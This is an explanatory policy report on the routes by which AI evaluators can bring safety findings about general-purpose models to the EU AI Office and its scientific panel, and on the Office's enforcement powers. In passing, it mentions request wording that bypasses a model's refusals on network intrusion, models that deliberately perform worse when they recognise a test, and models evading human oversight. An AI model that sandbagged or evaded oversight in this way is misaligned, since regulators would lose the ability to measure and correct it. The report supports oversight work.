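Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, people who voluntarily supply documents for formal proceedings agree that the developer's side may see them. The Commission gives access only after it has sent the developer its preliminary findings. Unredacted documents normally go to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who are not allowed to show them to the developer. The developer itself receives the documents that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from the outside experts too, if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the developer's need for the document in its defence.

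An evaluator should therefore mark its confidential passages and prepare a version without them. If the Commission asks for this and the evaluator doesn't respond, the Commission may treat the whole document as non-confidential. This could expose unpublished test questions, which lose much of their value once a developer has seen them.

An evaluator may also be able to go through a national authority. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the relevant market surveillance authority about a breach of the AI Act, and the Future of Life Institute points out that the article doesn't say the breach must concern an AI system. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model's developer if they need this for their own work. On this reading, an organisation could complain about a model to an authority in its own country, which could then take the matter to the Commission. The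 institute acknowledges that nobody has confirmed this interpretation in practice.

Two developments since then make it less promising. The Commission excluded the duties for models from its own Article 85 tool, which suggests it understands the article as a right to complain about systems. The Digital Omnibus also removed most of the developers' own chatbots from national authorities' jurisdiction. An authority would now need a different reason to get involved, such as an unrelated company having built a recruitment tool on the same model. If an evaluator knows of such a product, complaining to the national authority takes little effort, but the evaluator should also write to the AI Office.

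### Framing a finding as a breach of Article 55

Whichever route an evaluator uses, their report will be stronger if it alleges a breach of a specific duty. For models with systemic risk, the relevant duties are evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security (Article 55).

Suppose an evaluator discovers a way of wording requests that makes a released model help with network intrusions it would normally refuse. To show a breach of the AI Act, the evaluator needs to connect this failure to something the developer should have done. The failure alone isn't enough, because the Act doesn't require safeguards to work every time.

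The evaluator could begin their report by showing that Article 55 applies. They would name the exact model version, state where in the EU the developer offers it, and give a reason to think it is a systemic-risk model, such as an estimate of its training compute. They would also include the release date, because models released before August 2025 have a later compliance deadline.

The evaluator would then explain why the failure matters. If the model completed 2 of 40 intrusion tasks with ordinary requests and 31 with the special wording, the wording bypasses a safeguard that was preventing most of the harm. The evaluator should also state whether other available models offer the same help and how much skill the method takes, since a method anyone can copy from a web page creates more risk than one that takes an expert a week.

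The developer's response can support an allegation that it knew of a serious weakness and failed to reduce the risk. For example, the evaluator might have informed the developer on 3 March, received an acknowledgement on 5 March and found on 3 June that the same wording still worked. Under the Code, a developer must reassess its safety framework if it has reason to believe that its safeguards have become materially less effective in a way that undermines the framework. The evaluator can ask the AI Office to check whether the developer did this after 3 March. Developers that have signed the Code must give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks, so it can compare the developer's answer with what its framework promised.

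The developer may answer that it considered the finding and judged the remaining risk acceptable. This is a serious defence, because the Code lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, provided it justifies them. An evaluator has a stronger case if they can show that the company ignored its own criteria than if they only think the criteria are too lax. The published part of the company's framework is therefore worth reading closely before filing.

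Outsiders struggle to prove that a developer failed to evaluate its model properly, because few of them know which tests it ran, but contracted evaluators know how the developer handled their own test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code requires companies to give outside evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. If a company allowed only a few days with the finished chatbot and then cited the test as evidence of safety, the evaluator could report the poor access as a fault in the company's evaluation. The allegation may be useful even if the test found nothing alarming, since a weak test can miss dangerous abilities.

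An evaluator can describe an incident to the AI Office without knowing whether the developer has reported it, because the office can check its own records. The same is true of security failures. An evaluator that finds outsiders can download an unreleased model's weights should tell the developer immediately, and can then tell the AI Office when it found the weakness and when the developer fixed it.

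### Reaching the AI Office through the Code of Practice

Companies that have signed the Code must have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk before release. According to the Future of Life Institute, a company is exempt if it has shown that the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if it made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict rules on security and confidentiality.

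The company then sends the AI Office a report on the model, which must include any available reports from those evaluators. If no outside evaluator took part, the company must explain why. A contracted evaluator's findings can therefore reach the regulator before the public can use the model, without anyone making an accusation. Whistleblowers and complainants have no comparable automatic route.

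Confidentiality is the main weakness. The developer attaches an evaluator's report only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow, and evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. If the contract lets the developer veto sharing the results, the AI Office may receive only the developer's account of them. The same could happen if the evaluator presented its results in a meeting and never wrote a final report.

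Evaluators can prevent some of this when they negotiate the contract. They can ask for:

- permission for the developer to send the AI Office their full report
- enough time to finish it before the developer files its own
- confirmation of what the developer sent
- a right to answer the AI Office's questions directly.

An organisation whose report the developer left out could tell the AI Office that the report exists, if its contract allows this. The AI Office could then request the report from the developer.

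Under the Code, companies must also help people who have no contract with them report serious incidents, both to the company and to the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies must also look for incidents in research papers, media reports and incident databases, so they may see a published finding even if its author never contacts them. If the event qualifies, the company's report to the authorities must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

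A researcher with only public access can use this route, but the company decides whether the event was a serious incident. A test result that has harmed nobody usually doesn't count as one.

None of this applies in the same way to a company that hasn't signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission's list of signatories from August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the provisions on evaluators and incidents. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign.

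A company that has not signed the Code must still comply with Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that such a company may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. The company has made no commitment to use external evaluators or to pass on their reports. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission warned that these companies may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

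Evaluators with a concern about one of these companies can use the AI Office's tools on the same terms as for any other developer, but they have to base their argument on the Act rather than the Code. They can still cite the Code as a comparison. In 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Departing from the Code isn't a breach for a company that never signed it. But if most competitors run a particular test and one company runs neither that test nor a substitute, the AI Office has good reason to ask why.

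### Which route fits which evaluator?

| Position | Whistleblower tool | Complaint tool, for systems only | Downstream provider channel | Letter to the AI Office | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation organisation under contract | No, individuals only | Yes, under its own name | Only if it provides a product built on a model | Yes, if its contract allows | Its report can go to the AI Office with the developer's own |
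| Employee of that organisation | Probably | Yes, under their own name | No | Yes, subject to confidentiality duties | Through the employer's report |
| Individual contractor | Yes | Yes, under their own name | Only with a product of their own | Yes, subject to confidentiality duties | Can report serious incidents to the developer; their findings may also appear in its report |
| Researcher with public access | Probably not | Yes, under their own name | Only with a product of their own | Yes | Can report serious incidents to the developer |
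| Government tester | Uncertain, and secrecy rules may prevent it | In principle, but secrecy rules may prevent it | No | Yes, from one public body to another | The developer must consider findings that the AI Office passes on |

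## Can a finding reach the AI Office through its scientific panel?

A finding can reach the AI Office through the scientific panel if a member takes it up and at least 31 of the 60 members vote to forward it. Outsiders have no right to submit evidence to the panel, so they have to interest a member first. Several members have worked at evaluation organisations and would understand a technical finding quickly, but their employers' contracts with developers may leave them less free than other members to act on it.

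The panel is still worth approaching with a dangerous test result, because an alert requires neither actual harm nor a broken rule.

### What a qualified alert needs

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the panel may alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for being classed as a systemic-risk model.

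The risk ground suits most of what evaluators find. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof. The article doesn't define "concrete identifiable risk", but it seems to mean a particular danger from a particular model, not a general worry about AI and hacking. Finding C from the earlier examples, the trial of a model's help with biological weapons, would probably be specific enough. "At Union level" seems to require that the danger extend beyond one place or a few users. This is easier to argue for a model on sale across the EU than for one the developer has only used internally.

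The classification ground matters for models trained with less computing than the legal threshold. The Commission can still put such a model in the systemic-risk class, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. It considers factors such as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users. If a company trains a small model on the answers of a much larger one, and an evaluator finds that the small model completes hacking tasks equally well, the panel could have reason to suspect that the small model belongs in the class.

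An alert must include the developer's point of contact, a description of the facts and the panel's reasons for the alert. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered on its own initiative.

### From a draft to a decision

The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They can do this at any time, without a request from the AI Office.
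2. At least a simple majority of the panel's members votes for it.
3. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which it can also use to correct or withdraw the alert.
4. The AI Office evaluates the alert and decides within two weeks whether to use its powers over the model. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.
5. If the AI Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

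A two-week deadline is much better than what an evaluator gets by writing a letter. But the regulation doesn't require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert, and alerts aren't on the list of documents that the panel's Secretariat must publish. An evaluator who supplied the evidence might never learn what happened to it.

The majority must be of all members, not just those who vote, so an abstention apparently has the same effect as a vote against. The panel's rules of procedure could make a majority easier to reach, because the regulation allows them to include a "silence procedure", under which a proposal typically passes unless someone objects by a deadline. The Commission must publish these rules, but its page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, doesn't include them. It is therefore unclear how the panel votes in practice, or whether it has agreed on how to handle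 evidence from outsiders.

### Requesting documents from a developer

If the evidence is too weak for an alert, the panel can try to get more. One third of the members, or 20 people, can authorise a rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, to ask the AI Office to request information from a developer. Under the European Commission's regulation, the rapporteur must show that the panel can't do its work without the information and that the request is no broader than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete request. If it refuses, it must give reasons.

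This power could help with findings that outsiders can't confirm alone. For example, evaluators may suspect that a model deliberately performs worse when it recognises a test. They can't tell how often it does so in ordinary use, but the developer may have studied this. The panel could ask for any such study and then decide whether to send an alert.

The panel depends on the AI Office even here. Only a rapporteur can make the request, even if 20 members support it. The Commission or the Secretariat appoints rapporteurs after consulting the panel's chair, and the AI Office runs the Secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

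Only the rapporteur and two contributors may see what the developer hands over. If they propose an alert, the other panel members may have to vote on a description of evidence that they can't read. If an outsider ran the test and can share it freely, every member can read the evidence.

The panel can also influence information requests less formally. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after a special meeting in October 2026.

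### How an outsider can approach the panel

The regulation does not set up a channel for outsiders to contact the panel. The secure interface is for the panel's own alerts, and the regulation does not require the AI Office to forward letters or complaints to the panel.

Outsiders can formally be heard only through a thematic hearing. If at least three panel members want one, the chair may ask the Secretariat to organise it, and the panel can use the evidence to prepare an alert. Evaluators can't demand a hearing or an invitation to one. Because the European Commission must publish a hearing's participants and conclusions, it is a poor setting for an anonymous source or for details of how to get weapons advice from a model. A hearing would work better for questions about many models, such as how reliably current tests detect deception.

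Approaching a member informally is more realistic. The Commission publishes members' names, CVs and declarations of interests, so an evaluator can look for someone with the right expertise. That member can propose an alert based on the evidence. If the finding is less urgent, the member can suggest it as a topic for the panel's future work, as the Commission invited members to do at their November 2026 meeting.

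A good submission would contain the information required in the alert itself, including why the danger affects the EU. It should also make sense to people outside the field. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sought expertise ranging from biological risks to ways of measuring training compute, so many of the 31 members who have to agree will not be specialists in the subject. The evaluator should leave the most dangerous prompts out of the first message, since dozens of people may read it.

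Evaluators shouldn't ask a panel member to promise a vote, because members must "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" under Article 68 of the AI Act (quoted from the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Members must also keep information from their panel work confidential, so they may be unable to say whether the panel is considering a finding.

An evaluator who messages a panel member privately also takes a legal risk. A panel member is not one of the AI Office's reporting channels, so if the evaluator has a confidentiality agreement, the message may not have the same legal standing as a report through the whistleblower tool.

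### Who sits on the panel

The Commission announced the panel on 1 June 2026. Members serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission says most work in academia and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, has ten members on the panel. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. Another member, Mantas Mazeika, works at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit (CAIS, 2026).

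At least five members have a background in organisations that test models:

- Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, and Charlotte Stix has led its governance work.
- Hjalmar Wijk and Michael Chen have worked at METR.
- Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a Californian nonprofit that studies weaknesses in AI models and their safeguards.

The Commission's list gives only names and nationalities, so these affiliations come from the members' public careers. Readers can check whether they are still current in the declarations of interests, which the Commission publishes separately. Five members can request a hearing, but they would need 26 others to send an alert.

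### How independent members have to be

The independence rules apply mainly to the individual. Members serve in a personal capacity and can't represent their employer. Under the European Commission's regulation, they must not be employees of a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The call for applications omits that qualification. The regulation's wording is more sensible, because the call, read literally, would exclude anyone with a paid chatbot subscription, which is a contract with a provider.

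A contractor whom a developer pays directly for red teaming would almost certainly be ineligible for the panel. An employee of METR or Apollo Research is in a different position, because the developer's contract is with the organisation. If the developer also required that employee to sign a personal confidentiality agreement, eligibility is less clear, and the AI Office would have to judge whether the agreement could affect the employee's independence.

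The rules could also unintentionally exclude some evaluators. An evaluation company that qualifies as a downstream provider is also a provider of an AI system, so its employees may be ineligible for the panel.

Members must declare their interests from the past five years, including any support their research organisation received from bodies with an interest in the field. On the form in the European Commission's call, this support includes non-monetary support, which could include free access to models. A paid testing contract isn't clearly "research support", but the final question covers anything else that might undermine the member's independence.

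The Commission can appoint someone with a declared interest but exclude them from some meetings, from drafting or from votes. A member from Apollo Research could therefore help with an alert about one developer but be excluded from the panel's discussion of another. An alert needs a majority of all members, so excluding someone doesn't obviously reduce the number of votes required.

The AI Office may apply a stricter independence test to evaluation organisations than to the experts on its scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office is developing a scoring system for external evaluators and wants them to be free of a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. An organisation could score badly on financial independence while one of its employees sits on the panel.

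### Can a member use what they learned under a contract?

A panel member probably can't pass on a finding covered by a confidentiality agreement unless the agreement allows it. The panel's confidentiality rules protect information that members acquire through the panel's work, but they don't release members from promises made elsewhere. Article 90 allows the panel to include information it gathered itself in an alert, but this doesn't override a confidentiality agreement.

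Confidentiality agreements often allow disclosures that the law requires, but this exception is unlikely to help because the panel "may" send an alert and never has to. A clause that permits disclosure to regulators would be more useful, although a developer could argue that it covers the AI Office but not the 59 other experts on the panel. Evaluation organisations could avoid this dispute by naming the scientific panel in the contract.

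Suppose a panel member knows from their employer's work that a model helped with a cyberattack in 30 of 40 tests, but the developer has published only a vague summary. The member could point out that the summary lacks numbers and propose asking the developer for the full results, as any careful reader could. But asking for the report of a particular date, or telling colleagues that the results are alarming, would probably reveal something confidential. Some agreements also restrict the use of information, not only its disclosure, so even proposing a request for the full results carries some risk.

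A panel member who learned of a weakness through their employer's contract with the developer is also the most likely to have a conflict of interest, because of that contract. An outsider who found the same weakness with public access may therefore be a better source for the panel than a member who has known about it for months.

Information could also pass from the panel to a member's employer. A member who reads a developer's internal documents as rapporteur may later help their employer test that developer's models, or a competitor's. Members must promise to use the documents only for the panel's task, but what they read could still influence their later work. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a risk to confidentiality, and developers have good reason to press it to do so.

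### Should evaluators sit on the panel?

Zenner (2025) argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that an effective panel needs independent evaluators with direct experience of uncovering models' abilities and risks. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament but wrote in a personal capacity, complained that earlier EU expert groups had too many generalists. He accepted that many of the best experts have research grants or red-teaming contracts from industry, but thought this need not be a problem if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

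In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, which makes it impossible to manage conflicts of interest within the panel. ICCL also warns that developers will successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel isn't objectively impartial, and cites a recent pharmaceuticals case.

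The legal warning is the more serious problem for Zenner's position, since a court might consider one influential member's ties rather than the balance of the group. A developer could object that a rapporteur's employer takes money from its main competitor, or that evaluation organisations benefit from alarming findings because they increase demand for their tests. An alert alone doesn't penalise anyone, so the legal risk would arise mainly if the Commission relied on it in a later decision without checking the evidence itself.

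ICCL's objection applies to academics with industry grants as much as to evaluators, and a panel without either group would have few people who have tested a frontier model. It seems better to keep evaluators on the panel but exclude them from matters involving developers that pay their employers or give them special access. However, a few developers work with nearly every evaluation organisation, so this rule could exclude most of the evaluators from matters involving those developers.

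The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had also hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. That contract may give METR a more direct way to raise a general concern about loss of control than winning 31 votes on the panel. But a METR employee on the panel would then be advising one of their employer's clients, an interest that the ban on contracts with developers doesn't address.

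## What can the AI Office do with a report?

The AI Office can demand a developer's documents, test its model, take the model off the European market and fine the company, but an outsider's request almost never obliges it to do any of this. Most reports it takes seriously will probably lead first to a conversation between officials and the developer, without the evaluator present.

The AI Act gives some of these powers to the Commission and others to the AI Office. This makes little practical difference, because the Act treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission.

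### Which reports require an answer?

Under Article 89, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office "may" take the actions it needs to monitor developers. The articles on document requests, evaluations, risk reduction and fines also use "may". According to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, the Office can investigate on its own initiative, after monitoring a developer, or at a national authority's request. An evaluator's letter may persuade the Office to investigate on its own initiative, but can't require it to.

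What the AI Office owes in reply depends on who contacts it:

| Who contacts the AI Office | What it has to do, or has promised to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel, with a qualified alert | Decide whether to use its powers | Two weeks |
| National authority, about a system the AI Office supervises | State whether it will act, with reasons if it won't | Four months |
| Whistleblower | Confirm receipt, state whether the case is within its powers, give feedback | 7 working days, 14 working days, and three months (exceptionally six) |
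| Downstream provider, about a model | Examine the complaint; tell the complainant if it is ineligible | None |
| Anyone complaining about a system | Tell the complainant if the matter is outside its remit | None |
| Anyone writing a letter | Nothing specific | None |

Only a qualified alert or a national authority's request about a system leads to a decision by a fixed date, and an evaluator can't file either one directly. The national authority must send its request through its country's single point of contact. In March 2026, Marcelin found that the Commission's list had a contact for only eight of the 27 member states.

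The AI Office has promised whistleblowers only feedback, so it could keep that promise by telling them it has decided to do nothing. A downstream provider has a right to comment before a case closes only if the Commission has opened proceedings. If officials read a complaint and take no formal step, the complainant may hear nothing more.

### Talking to the developer first

The AI Office prefers to talk with a developer before using its formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogue as the "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, officials discuss with a developer how it assesses and reduces risks. The Commission planned to continue them after 2 August 2026, and perhaps intensify them. It may use its formal powers where dialogue isn't sufficient.

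In finding C from the earlier examples, a trial contradicts the developer's safety claim about biological weapons. If the evaluators send their data to the AI Office, officials might ask the developer to explain the contradiction. A developer that made an honest mistake might then correct its summary and add a safeguard within weeks.

But the evaluators can't respond to what the developer tells officials, and may never learn what it said, so it helps to address the developer's likely explanations in the original report. For example, if the developer is likely to argue that the trial's participants already had laboratory skills, the evaluators should explain how they screened them.

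### Requesting documents

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request the documentation that developers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. This is the easiest formal power to use, and it doesn't require evidence of a breach first.

The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

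For finding C, officials could ask for the study behind the developer's claim and the date it received the evaluators' results. They could also ask whether the developer's staff discussed the difference before publishing the summary.

Article 91 applies only to the model's provider, so the Commission can't use it to demand documents from an evaluation organisation. Evaluators with a confidentiality agreement therefore can't count on an order from the AI Office to release them from it. The Commission can request an evaluator's report from the provider if the provider has a copy, but it can't request raw data that only the evaluator has.

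### Testing the model

Under *Article 92*, also in the European Commission's edition, the AI Office can evaluate a model for either of two reasons, after consulting the AI Board:

- to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks at Union level from a model in the systemic-risk class.

A systemic-risk investigation doesn't require a document request first. The article mentions qualified alerts "in particular", which suggests that other evidence can also justify an evaluation. An evaluator who has found a dangerous ability but can't identify a breach should therefore ask for a systemic-risk investigation.

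Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls access to the model the most significant part of this power. The details are in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which entered into force on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026), eight days after enforcement began.

In that regulation, the European Commission set out a wide range of possible access:

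- an application programming interface (API), through which software sends the model requests
- internal access, up to every level that the developer gives its own employees
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure on which the developer runs the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model.

With the weights, officials could retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests and then measure what it can do. Changing the system's state during a test might help show whether the model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation. Outside evaluators rarely get this much access under contract.

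The access must suit the evaluation's purpose. Officials would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights to check whether a chatbot refuses a certain kind of request. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means of access and the deadline, and it can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Without such requirements, a developer could technically comply by offering a connection so slow that a test with thousands of prompts would take months.

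The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of officials' access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the officials' prompts might work out what they were looking for and fix only that.

Disabling the logs could also protect a source. If officials rerun an evaluator's exact prompts, the developer could match them to older logs and identify the account that first sent them. The regulation doesn't require officials to have logging disabled, so an evaluator who wants to stay anonymous should warn them of this risk and suggest that they reword the prompts.

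### Working for the AI Office as an expert

Some evaluators could do these tests themselves, because the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can recruit them through an open call for applications and keep a standing list for later evaluations. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts under the EU's procurement rules.

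Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider "or any other provider" over at least the 12 months before the evaluation, and any previous appointments to test models for the Commission.

Suppose a developer paid an organisation to test a model in November 2026, and the Commission wants an expert to test the same model in June 2027. The Commission must take the contract into account because it falls within the 12-month review period. It must do the same if the organisation worked only for a competitor. An unpaid access agreement is also a contract, though it is weaker evidence of financial dependence. Waiting a year doesn't guarantee an appointment, because the review can cover a longer period.

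The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify an evaluator who has such a contract. But Article 92 requires appointed experts to meet the same criteria as panel members, including independence from providers, so the Commission would need a good reason to overlook a recent payment from the developer of the model being tested. A contract with a competitor seems less serious, particularly if it was small and has ended. If the Commission disqualified everyone with a contract, it would lose many of the people who know how to do these tests.

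A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This high standard makes it harder for developers to delay evaluations by challenging every expert. The Commission may also end an appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

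The regulation doesn't forbid the Commission from appointing the organisation that raised the concern as an expert. The developer would probably argue that the organisation had already made up its mind, so it may be better for that organisation to share its method and let someone else run the test. Appointed experts also accept professional secrecy, so they couldn't freely publish their findings or pass them to officials in California.

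### Reducing the risk or removing the model

The Commission can request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate", under *Article 93* in the European Commission's edition:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- measures to reduce a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has led to serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

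The provision on compliance measures doesn't mention Article 55, which sets the duties on systemic risk. It is narrower than the Future of Life Institute's summary, which describes the power as covering developers' obligations generally. The Commission apparently has to evaluate a model before it can request better safeguards against a systemic risk. An outside test can lead to that evaluation but can't replace it.

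Article 93 sets no separate condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Read literally, this would let the Commission remove a model without evaluating it, although it might need an evaluation before requiring the developer to add a safeguard. A developer would challenge a removal that rested on thin evidence, so the Commission will probably want to test the model itself first. A recall would achieve little if the developer had already published the weights, because people could keep their copies.

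The Commission can fine a developer for not complying with one of these requests. But the developer has some procedural protection under Article 94, which Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists among the rules on supervising models. The article applies the general EU rules on market surveillance, which require authorities to give reasons for a measure and normally to hear the company before taking it.

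A case may end in an agreement. Before requesting measures, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to ask the person who reported the problem whether the offer is good enough.

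An outside evaluator can still test the developer's solution afterwards. The European Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the developer breaks binding commitments, the requested measures don't work, the systemic risk changes significantly, or the Commission relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. If a developer promised to block a method of getting weapons advice and it still works six months later, a short follow-up report could be more persuasive than the original.

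### Urgent orders

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These can include preventing a developer from making a model available on the market. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission needs two things:

- urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers
- a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination.

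An interim order requires evidence of a breach but no evaluation by the AI Office, so an outsider's evidence could matter more here than anywhere else in the process. A request to reduce risk under Article 93 does require an evaluation, even if there is no breach.

For finding C, the trial results alone would show a danger but not a breach. The case for an urgent order would be stronger if the evaluators could also show that the developer received their results before release and didn't reassess the risk. A breach may be harder to show for an unreleased model because the Act has an exclusion for research and development.

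The Commission's power to order interim measures might not survive a court challenge. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention such measures. The Commission introduced them in an implementing regulation, which the Act allows it to adopt to set out the details of evaluations and fining proceedings. A developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so an interim order only imposes the restriction earlier.

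The penalty for ignoring an interim order is also unclear. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure under Article 93, but doesn't mention interim orders. The Commission could still fine the developer for the breach that led to the order.

### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million.

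The Commission can impose a fine if a developer intentionally or negligently did one of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- ignored a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93
- refused access for an evaluation.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 55, even though the compliance measures in Article 93 don't cover that article. The Future of Life Institute argues that the first ground for fines, in Article 101(1)(a), probably also covers procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a model with high-impact capabilities.

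The requirement of intent or negligence gives evaluators another reason to keep dated records of their warnings. Without those records, a developer may plausibly say it didn't know its safeguard had failed.

Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late, but the developer can ask for an extension before the deadline.

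The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission must also consider commitments the developer made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. The five years restart if it requests information or model access, invites the developer to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time in court. An old finding can therefore still be useful if the developer already had the relevant duty at the time.

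### What happens to the evaluator's documents?

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, evaluators who voluntarily submit documents for proceedings accept that the developer's side may see them. Evaluators will submit nearly everything voluntarily, because Article 91 applies only to developers.

The regulation doesn't explain how this fits with the AI Office's promise of confidentiality to whistleblowers. The rule on volunteered documents applies to material that the Commission obtains for proceedings it has opened, so it may not cover a report that a whistleblower sent before then. But officials could later add that report to the file, so whistleblowers should remove anything that identifies them before they send it.

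The outside lawyers and technical experts who read unredacted documents for the developer can use those documents only for the case and related proceedings under the AI Act. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to documents the developer wasn't allowed to see.

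If the Commission disagrees that a passage is confidential, it must warn the evaluator before disclosing it. The evaluator then has one week to object, which is little time for a small organisation to find a lawyer. The Commission can overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the passage.

The scientific panel may offer slightly better protection. Developers have no right to see the panel's internal documents and correspondence, or the Commission's. An evaluator's data might still reach developers if the panel attached it to an alert and the Commission needed it to prove an infringement.

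Evaluators get much less information in return. They have no right to see the developer's reply or to correct mistakes in it. They also have no right to comment before the Commission closes a case, unless they are downstream providers whose complaint led to the proceedings. They can offer to answer technical questions, but officials don't have to accept.

### Inspections and daily penalties

The AI Office can inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises, but it has no equivalent power over models. The EU added this inspection power in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744). Officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to keep documents and data that officials may need later.

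The same law introduced daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, which add up until a company cooperates. For a company with €20 billion in yearly turnover, that is up to about €2.7 million a day. These penalties also apply only to companies responsible for systems under the AI Office's supervision.

For models, Article 101 gives the Commission power only to impose fines. It also mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, and the implementing regulation includes such payments in its time limits. But it would be risky for the Commission to rely on these passing references to charge a developer by the day.

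If a developer refuses to hand over a model, the Commission can fine it or restrict the model, but probably can't add a further fine for each day the developer refuses. It also can't carry out an unannounced inspection to look for a missing test result. Even if it could, inspections might not help much, since many leading developers do most of their work outside the EU.

Officials may still learn about a model by investigating a system. OpenAI's records about ChatGPT, for example, may include tests of the models behind it. The European Union allows the AI Office to use information from these investigations for the purposes of the AI Act, which seems to include the rules for models. But officials would first need a genuine concern about the system. If a finding involves both a model and a system, the evaluator should therefore describe the breach of each set of rules separately.

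### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough people to use these powers often. The largest developers each employ thousands of people and know their own models far better than officials do.

The EU tried to address this when it amended the Act. The AI Office must now receive adequate resources for enforcement, and a recital calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. But the new provision leaves the EU's normal budget procedure in place, so it doesn't guarantee any particular number of jobs.

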